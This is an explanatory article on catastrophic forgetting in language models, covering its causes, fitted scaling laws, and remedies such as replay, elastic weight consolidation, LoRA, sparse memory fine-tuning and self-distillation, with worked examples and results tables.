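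A model can forget because it has run out of room. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight. By those estimates, a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, which is several hundred gigabytes of text. When they then taught it Spanish, it got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved, even when they penalised changes to its old predictions. A model that had trained on only 20 tokens per weight, instead of 17,000, improved its Spanish under the same penalty without getting worse at English.

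When companies train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens of text per weight, they therefore use up spare capacity that the models would need to learn new things later.

The third cause, lost access, is the easiest to mistake for erasure. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their hometowns. The first group's answers came from the first half of a list of possible answers, and the second group's came from the second half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from the second half. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The first group never appeared in this later training, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

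The quickest way to reduce the error on the new people is to favor the second half of the list in general. Questions about hometowns all look alike inside the model, so this shift also affects the old people, and their correct answers get outscored. The model also rescales its internal signals to a fixed size, so a large general shift shrinks the signals specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with its answers, and training reverses most of it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. Subtracting the average shift from the model's output scores eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

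Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. Recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type helps predict who makes it, so the general shift stays useful and training never reverses it. In the product case, removing the largest component of the change to each block of weights still brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The shift that helped the model generalise about products therefore also kept it from recalling the old facts. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

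Researchers can tell the three causes apart by experiment.

| Cause | Training on old and new together | Attempts to recover the old knowledge without reteaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that erased it | The same network learns both | Fail |
| Exhausted capacity | The network still can't do both well, but a larger one can | Fail for whatever it has overwritten |
| Lost access | The same network learns both | Succeed |

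One way to test whether a language model has really lost an ability is to change the prompt, which sometimes brings the ability back. Another is to reteach the model a few of the facts it seems to have forgotten and test it on the rest. If the facts are arbitrary, like the hometowns of invented people, the retaught ones give no clue to the others, so any others the model now recalls must have been stored all along.

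A third test checks whether the network can still distinguish the old categories internally. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) froze image-classifying networks and trained a new, simple output layer, called a linear probe, on the old task. If the probe does as well as one trained before the forgetting, the network has kept the useful distinctions and only its original output layer has failed. Pretrained networks passed this test almost perfectly in their experiments. But because the probe is trained on old examples, passing doesn't show that the network could still use those distinctions unaided.

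Relearning speed is a weaker clue. French reports that early networks often relearned very quickly what they seemed to have completely forgotten, but that later work found cases where the loss was more severe. Fast relearning can also mean that the network has kept general skills that make any similar material easier to learn.

The causes can also act together. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the model's performance collapsed suddenly because it lost access to what it had learned, while actual erasure continued slowly. Researchers would have greatly overestimated the erasure if they had tested the model only when its performance was lowest, and would have missed the collapse if they had tested it only after the recovery.

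## How much do large language models forget?

Fine-tuning a language model on new material can leave what it already learned almost intact, or it can reduce its score on a knowledge test to the level of guessing. The damage depends mostly on how different the new material is, how far training moves the model's answers from its original ones, and whether developers mix in any old text. Model size also matters, though early studies disagreed about whether larger models forget more or less.

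### Do larger models forget less?

Research in 2022 suggested that larger models forget less. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from random starting weights. According to Google's summary of the work, this resistance grew steadily with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that increasing a network's width alone reduces forgetting by a surprisingly large amount.

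A year later Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an openly available model, on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying a text, explaining an answer and writing a headline. After each task they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The last column below gives the average drop over the five stages, as a percentage of the starting score.

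| Weights | MMLU before | MMLU after all five tasks | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

Guessing gives 25%, so all four models ended up at about the level of guessing. The largest model dropped furthest because it started highest, at 8.1 points above guessing. It lost 7.5 of those points, while the smallest started only 2.2 points above and lost them all. Luo and colleagues mention this explanation themselves. On this test, the study shows severe forgetting at every size but doesn't show that greater size makes it worse.

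On the reasoning tests, the largest model lost 9.9 points and the smallest lost 5.4. This difference is harder to dismiss because these scores stayed further from chance. The largest model still finished 7 points ahead of the smallest.

A fairer comparison would start the models at the same level and teach them the same amount. Marek and colleagues did this in 2026 by pretraining models of different sizes to the same loss on general web text, then fine-tuning each on mathematical text until it reached a fixed target loss. The larger models forgot less, whether or not they were also trained to preserve their old predictions. But most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

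### What the fitted laws predict

Two teams have fitted formulas for forgetting, much as others did for pretraining loss. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. He fine-tuned it either on examples of following instructions or on 100 news articles that came out after the model's original training. He measured forgetting by how badly the tuned model predicted the original model's own choices of next token on Wikipedia text. The results lay close to a straight line:

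*forgetting = s − c × L*

where *L* is the loss on the new material and *s* and *c* are fitted constants. The slope *c* was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so each fall of 0.1 in the new loss added about 0.17 or 0.11 to forgetting.

Kalajdzievski used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When he varied the number of added weights, the results stayed near the same line. Training fewer weights or stopping early therefore reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less. Forgetting rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and the loss on the new data fell in the same pattern. He infers that larger models forget more mainly because they fit the new data better, which could also explain Luo and colleagues' result, but he tested only one size of model.

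His experiments also show that a model's answers can change much more than its overall test score. After 200 steps of training on instructions, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions. It got some questions right that it used to get wrong, and missed others that it used to get right. Some of the answers that changed were probably guesses to begin with, so the disagreement may overstate what the model lost.

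The effect on safety was clearer. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. It refused 24 after training on the news articles and 16 after training on the instructions, although neither dataset was meant to weaken its safeguards. Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's biases. Luo and colleagues' largest model preferred stereotyped sentences about physical appearance 75% of the time before training on the five tasks and 64% of the time afterward.

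A more detailed law comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. The team, at Apple, trained five sizes of model, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on 12 kinds of new text. They measured how much the loss on the original pretraining text rose:

*rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E*

Here *D* is the number of tokens of new text, *N* is the number of weights and *p* is the share of old text in the mix. The other letters are constants that differ between kinds of new text. Since *α* ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, doubling the number of weights cuts the first term by 20% to 43%. Doubling the amount of new text raises that term by 7% to 39%.

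The table applies the formula to 30 million tokens of new text. The results are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| New text | 41 million weights, no old text | 41 million weights, 1% old text | 1.27 billion weights, no old text | 1.27 billion weights, 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
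| Maths exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A rise of 1.82 in loss divides the typical probability of the correct token by about six, which ruins the model for general use, while a rise of 0.07 lowers that probability by only 7%. The small model forgets about ten times more from maths exercises than from Wikipedia, because the exercises are much less like its pretraining text. Mixing in some pretraining text also helps most when the new text differs most from it. When the new text is scientific papers, mixing in 1% pretraining text reduces forgetting about as much as cutting the amount of new text a hundredfold. In one run, that 1% was only about 600,000 tokens.

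The constant *E*, about 0.05 or 0.06, remains even with plenty of old text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, because fine-tuning at a higher rate than the final pretraining rate undoes some of the improvement in the model's predictions from late in pretraining. So in the mildest cases, most of the measured rise has little to do with the new material.

The formula predicted the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%. That error is a percentage of the whole loss, and the increase caused by fine-tuning is often a small part of the whole, so the formula predicts the increase itself less precisely. When the team fitted the formula only to smaller models and datasets, it still predicted the loss for larger ones to within 0.83%. But all five models had trained on roughly 80 to 125 tokens per weight. The formula may underestimate forgetting in small models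 that have trained on thousands of tokens per weight and have little spare capacity.

### Forgetting that a prompt can reverse

A fine-tuned model may retain some of the abilities it seems to have forgotten but fail to use them. In 2023 Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed that such a model misidentifies the task in a prompt, favouring the tasks it was just trained on. The fine-tuning data were mostly in English, so the researchers translated their test questions into other languages to make them less like that data. The models regained some of their old abilities without further training.

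Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In controlled experiments on an artificial dataset, they traced much of the drop in performance to the first steps of training on a new task. Those steps disrupted what they call task alignment, roughly the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. Brief training on a few old examples can undo this kind of forgetting, which suggests that most of the knowledge had survived.

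Luo and colleagues may have measured some of this loss of access too. The MMLU score of their LLaMA 7B model fell from 37.3% to 24.1% over the five tasks. The score of Alpaca, which is the same model after extra training on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. Those instructions can't have taught it many of the facts that MMLU tests. They more likely strengthened its tendency to answer whatever question it gets. But Luo and colleagues didn't try to recover the lost answers, so their figures can't establish how much knowledge the models had actually lost.

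This distinction affects estimates of how well a model can keep learning. If most of a drop in performance comes from the model failing to access facts it still stores, a developer can repair it with little effort. Until then, users get the same wrong answers as they would from a model that had lost the facts permanently.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-weight model, on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Then they tested its old abilities on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

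A method could seem to forget less only because it taught the model less, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at the same score on the new task. As that score rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. The team found a similar difference when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

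The explanation they propose is that RL changes a model's answers less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))*

The sum runs over every possible answer *y*, which the original model gives with probability *p₀(y)* and the tuned model with probability *p(y)*. The divergence is zero if no probability has changed, and becomes large if the tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often.

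Suppose a model asked to name an even number gets it right 80% of the time. Models A and B are two versions of it after further training.

| Answer | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 1% |
| 4 | 30% | 37% | 98% |
| 7 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Share correct | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.20 |

Both are right 99% of the time, but B has moved about five times as far. RL tends to produce something like A. The model makes its own attempts, answers "2" more often than "4", and gets the same reward for both, so both answers become more likely in roughly their old proportions. Supervised fine-tuning on examples where the answer is always "4" produces B. In the real experiments, other models wrote the example answers for maths and chemistry, and their solutions could be quite unlike Qwen's own.

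RL on a large model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the team tested the idea on a small image network. The network had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as correct for an even image. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at clothes. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while the size of the change to the weights accounted for at most 58%.

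They also worked out which correct labels would change the network's original answers least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. So RL's advantage comes from the answers the model learns from, and supervised training can have the same advantage with well-chosen examples. A version of RL that learned only from its successes also caused little forgetting, which rules out the penalty for wrong answers as the main reason RL forgets less.

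This measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it on the new task, without the old training data. It's a rougher guide for language models, where it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but it reported a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which accounts for about 27% of the variation on a straight-line fit. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Two changes of the same size can affect quite different abilities, so a single number is unlikely to predict forgetting fully. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how a large divergence on a new task damages old skills.

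### Evidence from larger models

Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated the supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, in one of the few tests to go above 7 billion. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. Models that reached a high score in chemistry always lost a substantial part of their old scores.

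This seems to conflict with the smaller experiments, in which size clearly helped. One possible reason is that Bethune and colleagues measured loss on general text, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured test scores. A model may still be good at predicting ordinary prose after it has stopped answering questions in the expected way. It's also possible that imitating another model's chemistry answers changes large and small models about equally. Repeating the comparison with RL, or with old text mixed into the training data, would help separate these explanations.

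Few measurements of forgetting in the largest commercial models have been published, and not all of them are trustworthy. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that 20 leading models lost 28 to 47 percentage points in coding after fine-tuning on maths and then medicine. These figures are unreliable. Ten of the models are closed, and Lundstrom-Imanov doesn't explain how he fine-tuned them. OpenAI had withdrawn one of them, GPT-4.5, from its API about a year earlier. The paper also gives Llama 4 Scout the same coding score, 35.1%, after the maths stage alone and after both stages, and some of its references are garbled.

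Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes the best case for optimism about large models. He cites the success of training in stages, as well as image experiments in which wider networks forgot less. In those networks, the corrections for each task changed fewer weights and overlapped less with the corrections for other tasks. He adds that pretraining protects larger models more than smaller ones. He thinks earlier research exaggerated the problem because it mostly used small networks trained on long series of tasks.

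He and his colleagues go further and suggest that scaling works partly because larger models forget less. A rare fact may appear once in the training data and not again for billions of tokens. A small model will have overwritten it by then, while a larger one may still retain enough of it to build on. If that's right, some of the improvement that scaling laws describe comes from better retention.

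Lampinen claims that scale and pretraining have substantially reduced interference but accepts that they haven't eliminated it. The controlled studies support this. The 14-billion-weight result shows that size alone doesn't prevent forgetting when a model is trained to imitate a narrow set of examples. But developers' own training stages can avoid such forgetting because they use varied material and often penalise the model for moving far from its earlier answers.

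### When forgetting is severe and when it is mild

Forgetting is worst when the new material is narrow and unlike the original text, the training mix contains no old data, and training continues until the model closely imitates the new answers. Marek and colleagues produced an extreme example by teaching a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to do a variant of addition. Under ordinary training, each new skill wiped out the earlier ones.

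Bethune and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on scientific papers can undo up to 80% of the progress the smallest models made in pretraining. Larger models lose a smaller share, but pretraining them takes so much more compute that the lost share can represent more computing time.

In Marek and colleagues' experiments, models forgot less when they were fine-tuned at a low learning rate, and also when they had been pretrained at a high one. Halving the learning rate during fine-tuning roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and below a certain rate, the extra steps did not reduce forgetting any further.

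Forgetting is mild when the new text resembles the old, when training includes a little of the old text, or when a model with spare capacity learns from its own successful attempts. It can be mild even when the new task is quite unfamiliar. Marek and colleagues taught a version of Llama with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but penalising changes to its predictions on general text during training prevented almost all of that loss.

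## Which remedies for forgetting work, and what do they cost?

Developers can prevent most forgetting during a single round of new training. The most dependable way is to mix in some old material, but a few newer methods work almost as well without it. Over long sequences of tasks, the remedies still do worse than training one model on everything at once, and each either needs extra compute or storage or makes the model somewhat less able to learn.

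### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the training error includes errors on both old and new examples, as it did when the two-weight network trained on its two tasks together.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured how much old text a language model needs to limit forgetting. They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of English text, then trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mostly German with some of the old English text mixed in. The learning rate was low by the end of pretraining, so they raised it and then gradually lowered it again.

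| Share of old text | Loss on English | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining from scratch on all 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on English was 2.17. Without replay, the typical probability of the correct English token fell to a quarter of what it had been. Replacing 1% of the German with old text prevented about half of the rise in English loss, and replacing 25% prevented nearly nine-tenths. With 25% replay, the model had the same average loss over the two languages as the retrained model, 1.75, and the update took 40% of the compute of retraining. Replay made the model slightly worse at German because old text took the place of new text.

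Models need less replay when the new training data is closer to the old. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched a model with 10 billion weights from one English dataset to another, 5% replay gave an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for retraining on twice as many tokens. They also point to DeepSeek, which continued pretraining one of its models on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

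Replay requires the old data, which people who download an open model usually don't have. But a language model can write text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues gave a version of Llama nothing except the marker that opens a text, and it produced the beginnings of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They used such samples as replay, and trained the model to minimise

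*L = L_new + λ × L_replay*

where *L_new* is the loss on the new material, *L_replay* is the change in the model's predictions on the replayed text and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The tiny model that had lost each skill as it learned the next now kept all four. In a larger test, with 205 million weights, self-generated text protected the model as well as real pretraining text did.

How developers use replayed text also matters. The penalty that protected Llama's older abilities while it learned Verilog worked even with text from another model's pretraining data. When the team instead trained Llama to imitate that text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because the text was also new material for it to learn.

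In most of these experiments, half the text in each training step was replay, which roughly doubles the compute per step, and the penalty also requires predictions from a frozen copy of the old model. Replay offsets some of this extra compute by making it safe to train at a higher learning rate, and so in fewer steps. Repeating the method over many updates could be riskier, because if each version of a model generated the replay text for the next, rare facts might disappear, as they do in model collapse.

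Developers can also choose when to replay old examples. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a schedule from research on human memory, in which people review new material after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. The method keeps 2% of each task's examples and defines a "day" as the distance the model's weights move in the first 24 training steps. It replays old examples whenever the total movement reaches the next point on the schedule. During replay, it also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, more strongly when they have been changing quickly.

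With the same total amount of replay, this schedule averaged 42.5% on a sequence of 15 language tasks, compared with 40.9% for evenly spaced replay and 37.2% for the schedule in reverse. Good timing therefore raised the score slightly, by 1.6 points over even spacing, while bad timing lowered it by 3.7 points.

### Penalties on changing important weights

A developer can also protect old tasks by making it costly to change the weights they depend on most. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

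*L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − aᵢ)²*

Here *L_B* is the error on task B, *wᵢ* is the current value of weight *i*, *aᵢ* is its value after task A, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. *Fᵢ* is the weight's importance, which the program estimates from how much small changes in the weight alter the network's predictions on task A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, and it pulls harder on important weights.

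In the two-weight network, the answer to A is *w₁ + w₂*, so both weights are equally important and each *Fᵢ* is 1. Training on A ended at (0.5, 0.5). If we count B's error as half the squared difference between output and target, a penalty of strength 1 gives

*L = ½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²*

The first term pulls *w₁* towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 0.5, so it settles at 0.25. Nothing moves *w₂*.

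| Method | *w₁* | *w₂* | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| EWC, strength 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| EWC, strength 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Penalty that includes interactions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) ends at a compromise between tasks A and B that solves neither. Strengthening its penalty lowers the error on A but raises the error on B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 0.5.

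EWC fails here because it treats each weight separately. The answer to A doesn't change if one weight falls and the other rises by the same amount. A penalty of ½(*Δ₁* + *Δ₂*)², where *Δ₁* and *Δ₂* are the changes in the two weights, is zero for such changes, so training reaches (0, 1) and solves both tasks. Expanding this penalty gives the term *Δ₁Δ₂*, which EWC leaves out.

EWC leaves these terms out because there are too many of them. As *Continual Learning* (2020) explains, the full table of importance has an entry for every pair of weights, while EWC stores one number per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC's 7 billion numbers still take as much storage as another copy of the model, and EWC also needs the old weights.

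EWC does better when the tasks can use different weights, because the new task can then change weights that matter little to the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games, where playing all ten at human level would earn the maximum total score of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, since the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it also had other aids, including a separate store of recent experience and a few reserved weights for each game.

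Developers can apply the same idea to a language model with fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that an EWC-like penalty on the added weights preserved about 4 percentage points more of the model's old ability. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned more slowly or learned less.

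Gradient projection blocks harmful changes instead of penalising them. In the two-weight network, suppose a training step on B would lower *w₁* by 0.1, which would also lower the answer to A by 0.1. The program removes the part of the change that affects A, so *w₁* falls by 0.05 and *w₂* rises by 0.05. Repeating this moves the weights along a line to (0, 1), and the answer to A stays at 1 throughout.

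But each protected task leaves less freedom for later ones. Once the program protects both A and B, the two-weight network can't change at all. A large model can change in billions of directions, but it also has far more to protect. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes O-LoRA, a variant that needs fewer resources. It stores no old examples and gives each new task its own set of directions, nearly at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

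Researchers also use projection to correct individual facts inside a model. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, this has made long series of corrections much safer, but correcting one fact often doesn't update the facts that follow from it. A model that has learned the name of a country's new president may still name the old president's spouse as the first lady.

### Training only some of the weights

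LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses its added weights as a small correction to the frozen original ones. A model stores its weights in large tables. For a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, *A* with 16 columns and *B* with 16 rows, and uses

*W + γ × A × B*

where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. The thin tables contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank lets the correction be more complex.

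*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. Even at a high rank of 256, LoRA solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full training. LoRA averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, while full training averaged 54.5%. Full training nearly matched LoRA's programming score after 4 billion tokens, so LoRA needed about five times as much text.

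LoRA compared less favourably with full training on mathematical text. The two methods preserved the model's old abilities almost equally well, but the model solved 29.3% of a set of maths problems after full training and 20.3% after LoRA. Biderman and colleagues explain that full training makes corrections with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings allow.

Other comparisons give mixed results on how well LoRA protects old knowledge. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new material equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. Training few weights doesn't guarantee small changes in a model's answers, because a small correction can affect every answer.

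A developer can keep a separate LoRA correction for each task, so that learning one can't damage another. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such modular methods as strong at preventing forgetting and needing little compute to train. But the system grows with every task and takes slightly longer to answer, and what it learns on one task is less likely to help with the next. It may also need to know which task a user has in mind to choose the right correction.

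Sparse memory fine-tuning goes further and changes only the weights that a new fact uses and ordinary text rarely does. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer looks things up in a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds 1,024 trainable numbers, and the model reads only a few slots for each token. To teach it a fact, the program

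1. runs the model on several rewordings of the fact and counts how often it reads each slot,
2. ranks the slots, favouring those the model reads often for this fact but rarely for a sample of general text, and
3. trains the 500 highest-ranked slots and freezes everything else.

The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and used Natural Questions, an older question-answering test, to measure how much it forgot. Its score fell by 89% under full fine-tuning, by 71% under LoRA and by 11% under the sparse method, with which it learned at least as much of the new material. Ranking the slots matters, because training every slot that the model read still caused severe forgetting.

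This method adds about a billion memory weights, and the team had to pretrain the model with the memory layer in place. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding memory layers to already trained models. It also reports that the model learned quickly and forgot very little this way, while with full fine-tuning it learned little and its ability to solve maths problems was badly damaged.

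A result from October 2026 needs no extra layer. For each token in its vocabulary, a language model has a list of numbers, called an output embedding, that it uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. When a model trains on Korean, for example, many of its English tokens rarely appear, but each training step can still change their embeddings. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models and found that forgetting was concentrated in the embeddings of these rarely seen tokens.

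They therefore changed one line of the training program to protect these embeddings. Across models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming new learning, except in one of the eight settings, where training was unstable. The change needs no old data and almost no extra compute. Combined with replay, it removed about 80% of the forgetting in a Qwen model that was learning Korean. The protection has to operate during training, since repairing the same embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost. It will probably help less when the new material uses much the same vocabulary as the old.

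### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation because the model learns from its own attempts, but the method requires a way to score those attempts. On-policy distillation gets a similar benefit from a teacher model. The student model writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

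*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees an expert's answer to the question.

1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the same question together with the expert's answer.
3. The program compares the two sets of probabilities at every token of the student's answer and adjusts the student towards the teacher.
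4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too.

On a test of using software tools, the teacher solved 42% of the problems without the expert's answers and all of them after seeing those answers. It didn't simply copy the expert, because its answers stayed much closer to the original model's than those of a model trained to imitate the expert.

The team tested the method on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. The table shows the results of teaching it to answer chemistry questions.

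| Training | Chemistry questions | Average of six older tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% |
| Imitating expert answers | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Imitation, then distillation from the original model | 66.0% | 60.2% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% |

The model lost 12 points on its older abilities after imitation and one point after self-distillation. The third row shows an attempt to repair the damage afterwards. The model answered general questions with its original version as the teacher, and regained a little over half of what it had lost.

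Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. The team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model to know about. After training directly on the articles, the model got only 9% of answers fully correct. Training it to imitate answers to questions about the articles gave 80%, and self-distillation gave 89%, close to the 91% it achieved when given the right article. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, such as which countries had needed international aid, self-distillation scored 98% and imitation 80%.

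Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of imitation and four times as long, because the model has to write an answer for every question. It also needs a model that learns well from an example in its prompt. Qwen did worse under self-distillation than under imitation with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. If that trend continues, larger models will be easier to teach without forgetting, a benefit of scale that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

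A method that keeps a model close to its old behaviour makes it hard to change that behaviour much. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble training a model that answers directly to reason at length first. The student model also sometimes learned phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although it had not been given a text.

### New architectures and self-editing

The methods above adapt training to models that were not designed to keep learning. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, proposes a different design, called Hope. An ordinary language model stores much of its knowledge in blocks of weights that stop changing after pretraining. Hope replaces each of these blocks with a chain of blocks that keep learning at different speeds. For example, a block that updates every 100 steps adds up the corrections from those steps and applies them all at once.

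The fast blocks adapt to recent text and may soon overwrite what they learned earlier, but the slower blocks still hold it. In some versions, training also sets the starting values of the fast blocks, so older knowledge can return to them. Updating takes less compute because the slower blocks change less often. If four equally large blocks update every 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, an average step updates 1.11 of them, or 28% of the weights in the chain.

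This is a reason to expect slower forgetting, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps any particular piece of knowledge. The slow blocks also change eventually, and nothing in the update rule stops new material from overwriting what they store about a subject that hasn't come up for long enough. A developer may still need replay, though perhaps less often.

SEAL, a method from MIT, has a model write its own training material without changing the model's design. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes how the model uses new material to write "self-edits", which consist of training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. SEAL fine-tunes the model on each self-edit and tests the result, then trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked. This takes a lot of compute because judging each self-edit requires a short training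 run and a test.

SEAL improves what a model learns from new material, but its reward doesn't depend on what the model forgets. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on earlier material gradually declined over a series of self-edits. It suggests that the model could also write test questions about each text while the text is still in its context. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that measures forgetting after each proposed edit, then accepts, weakens or rejects the edit. Such a check limits forgetting by giving up some learning, and it can only detect losses that its tests cover.

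### Comparison with full retraining

Feng and colleagues compared many of these methods under the same conditions. They trained a Qwen model with 600 million weights on 15 language tasks, one after another, and then tested it on all of them.

| Method | Average score after all 15 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0% |
| EWC | 44.8% |
| O-LoRA | 54.1% |
| Simple replay | 65.1% |
| FOREVER | 69.4% |
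| Training on all tasks together | 77.8% |

Simple replay closes about 70% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and training on everything together, and FOREVER closes 80%. Methods that don't store examples do much worse, and their ranking isn't consistent. On another sequence of 15 tasks, EWC beat O-LoRA by 9 points.

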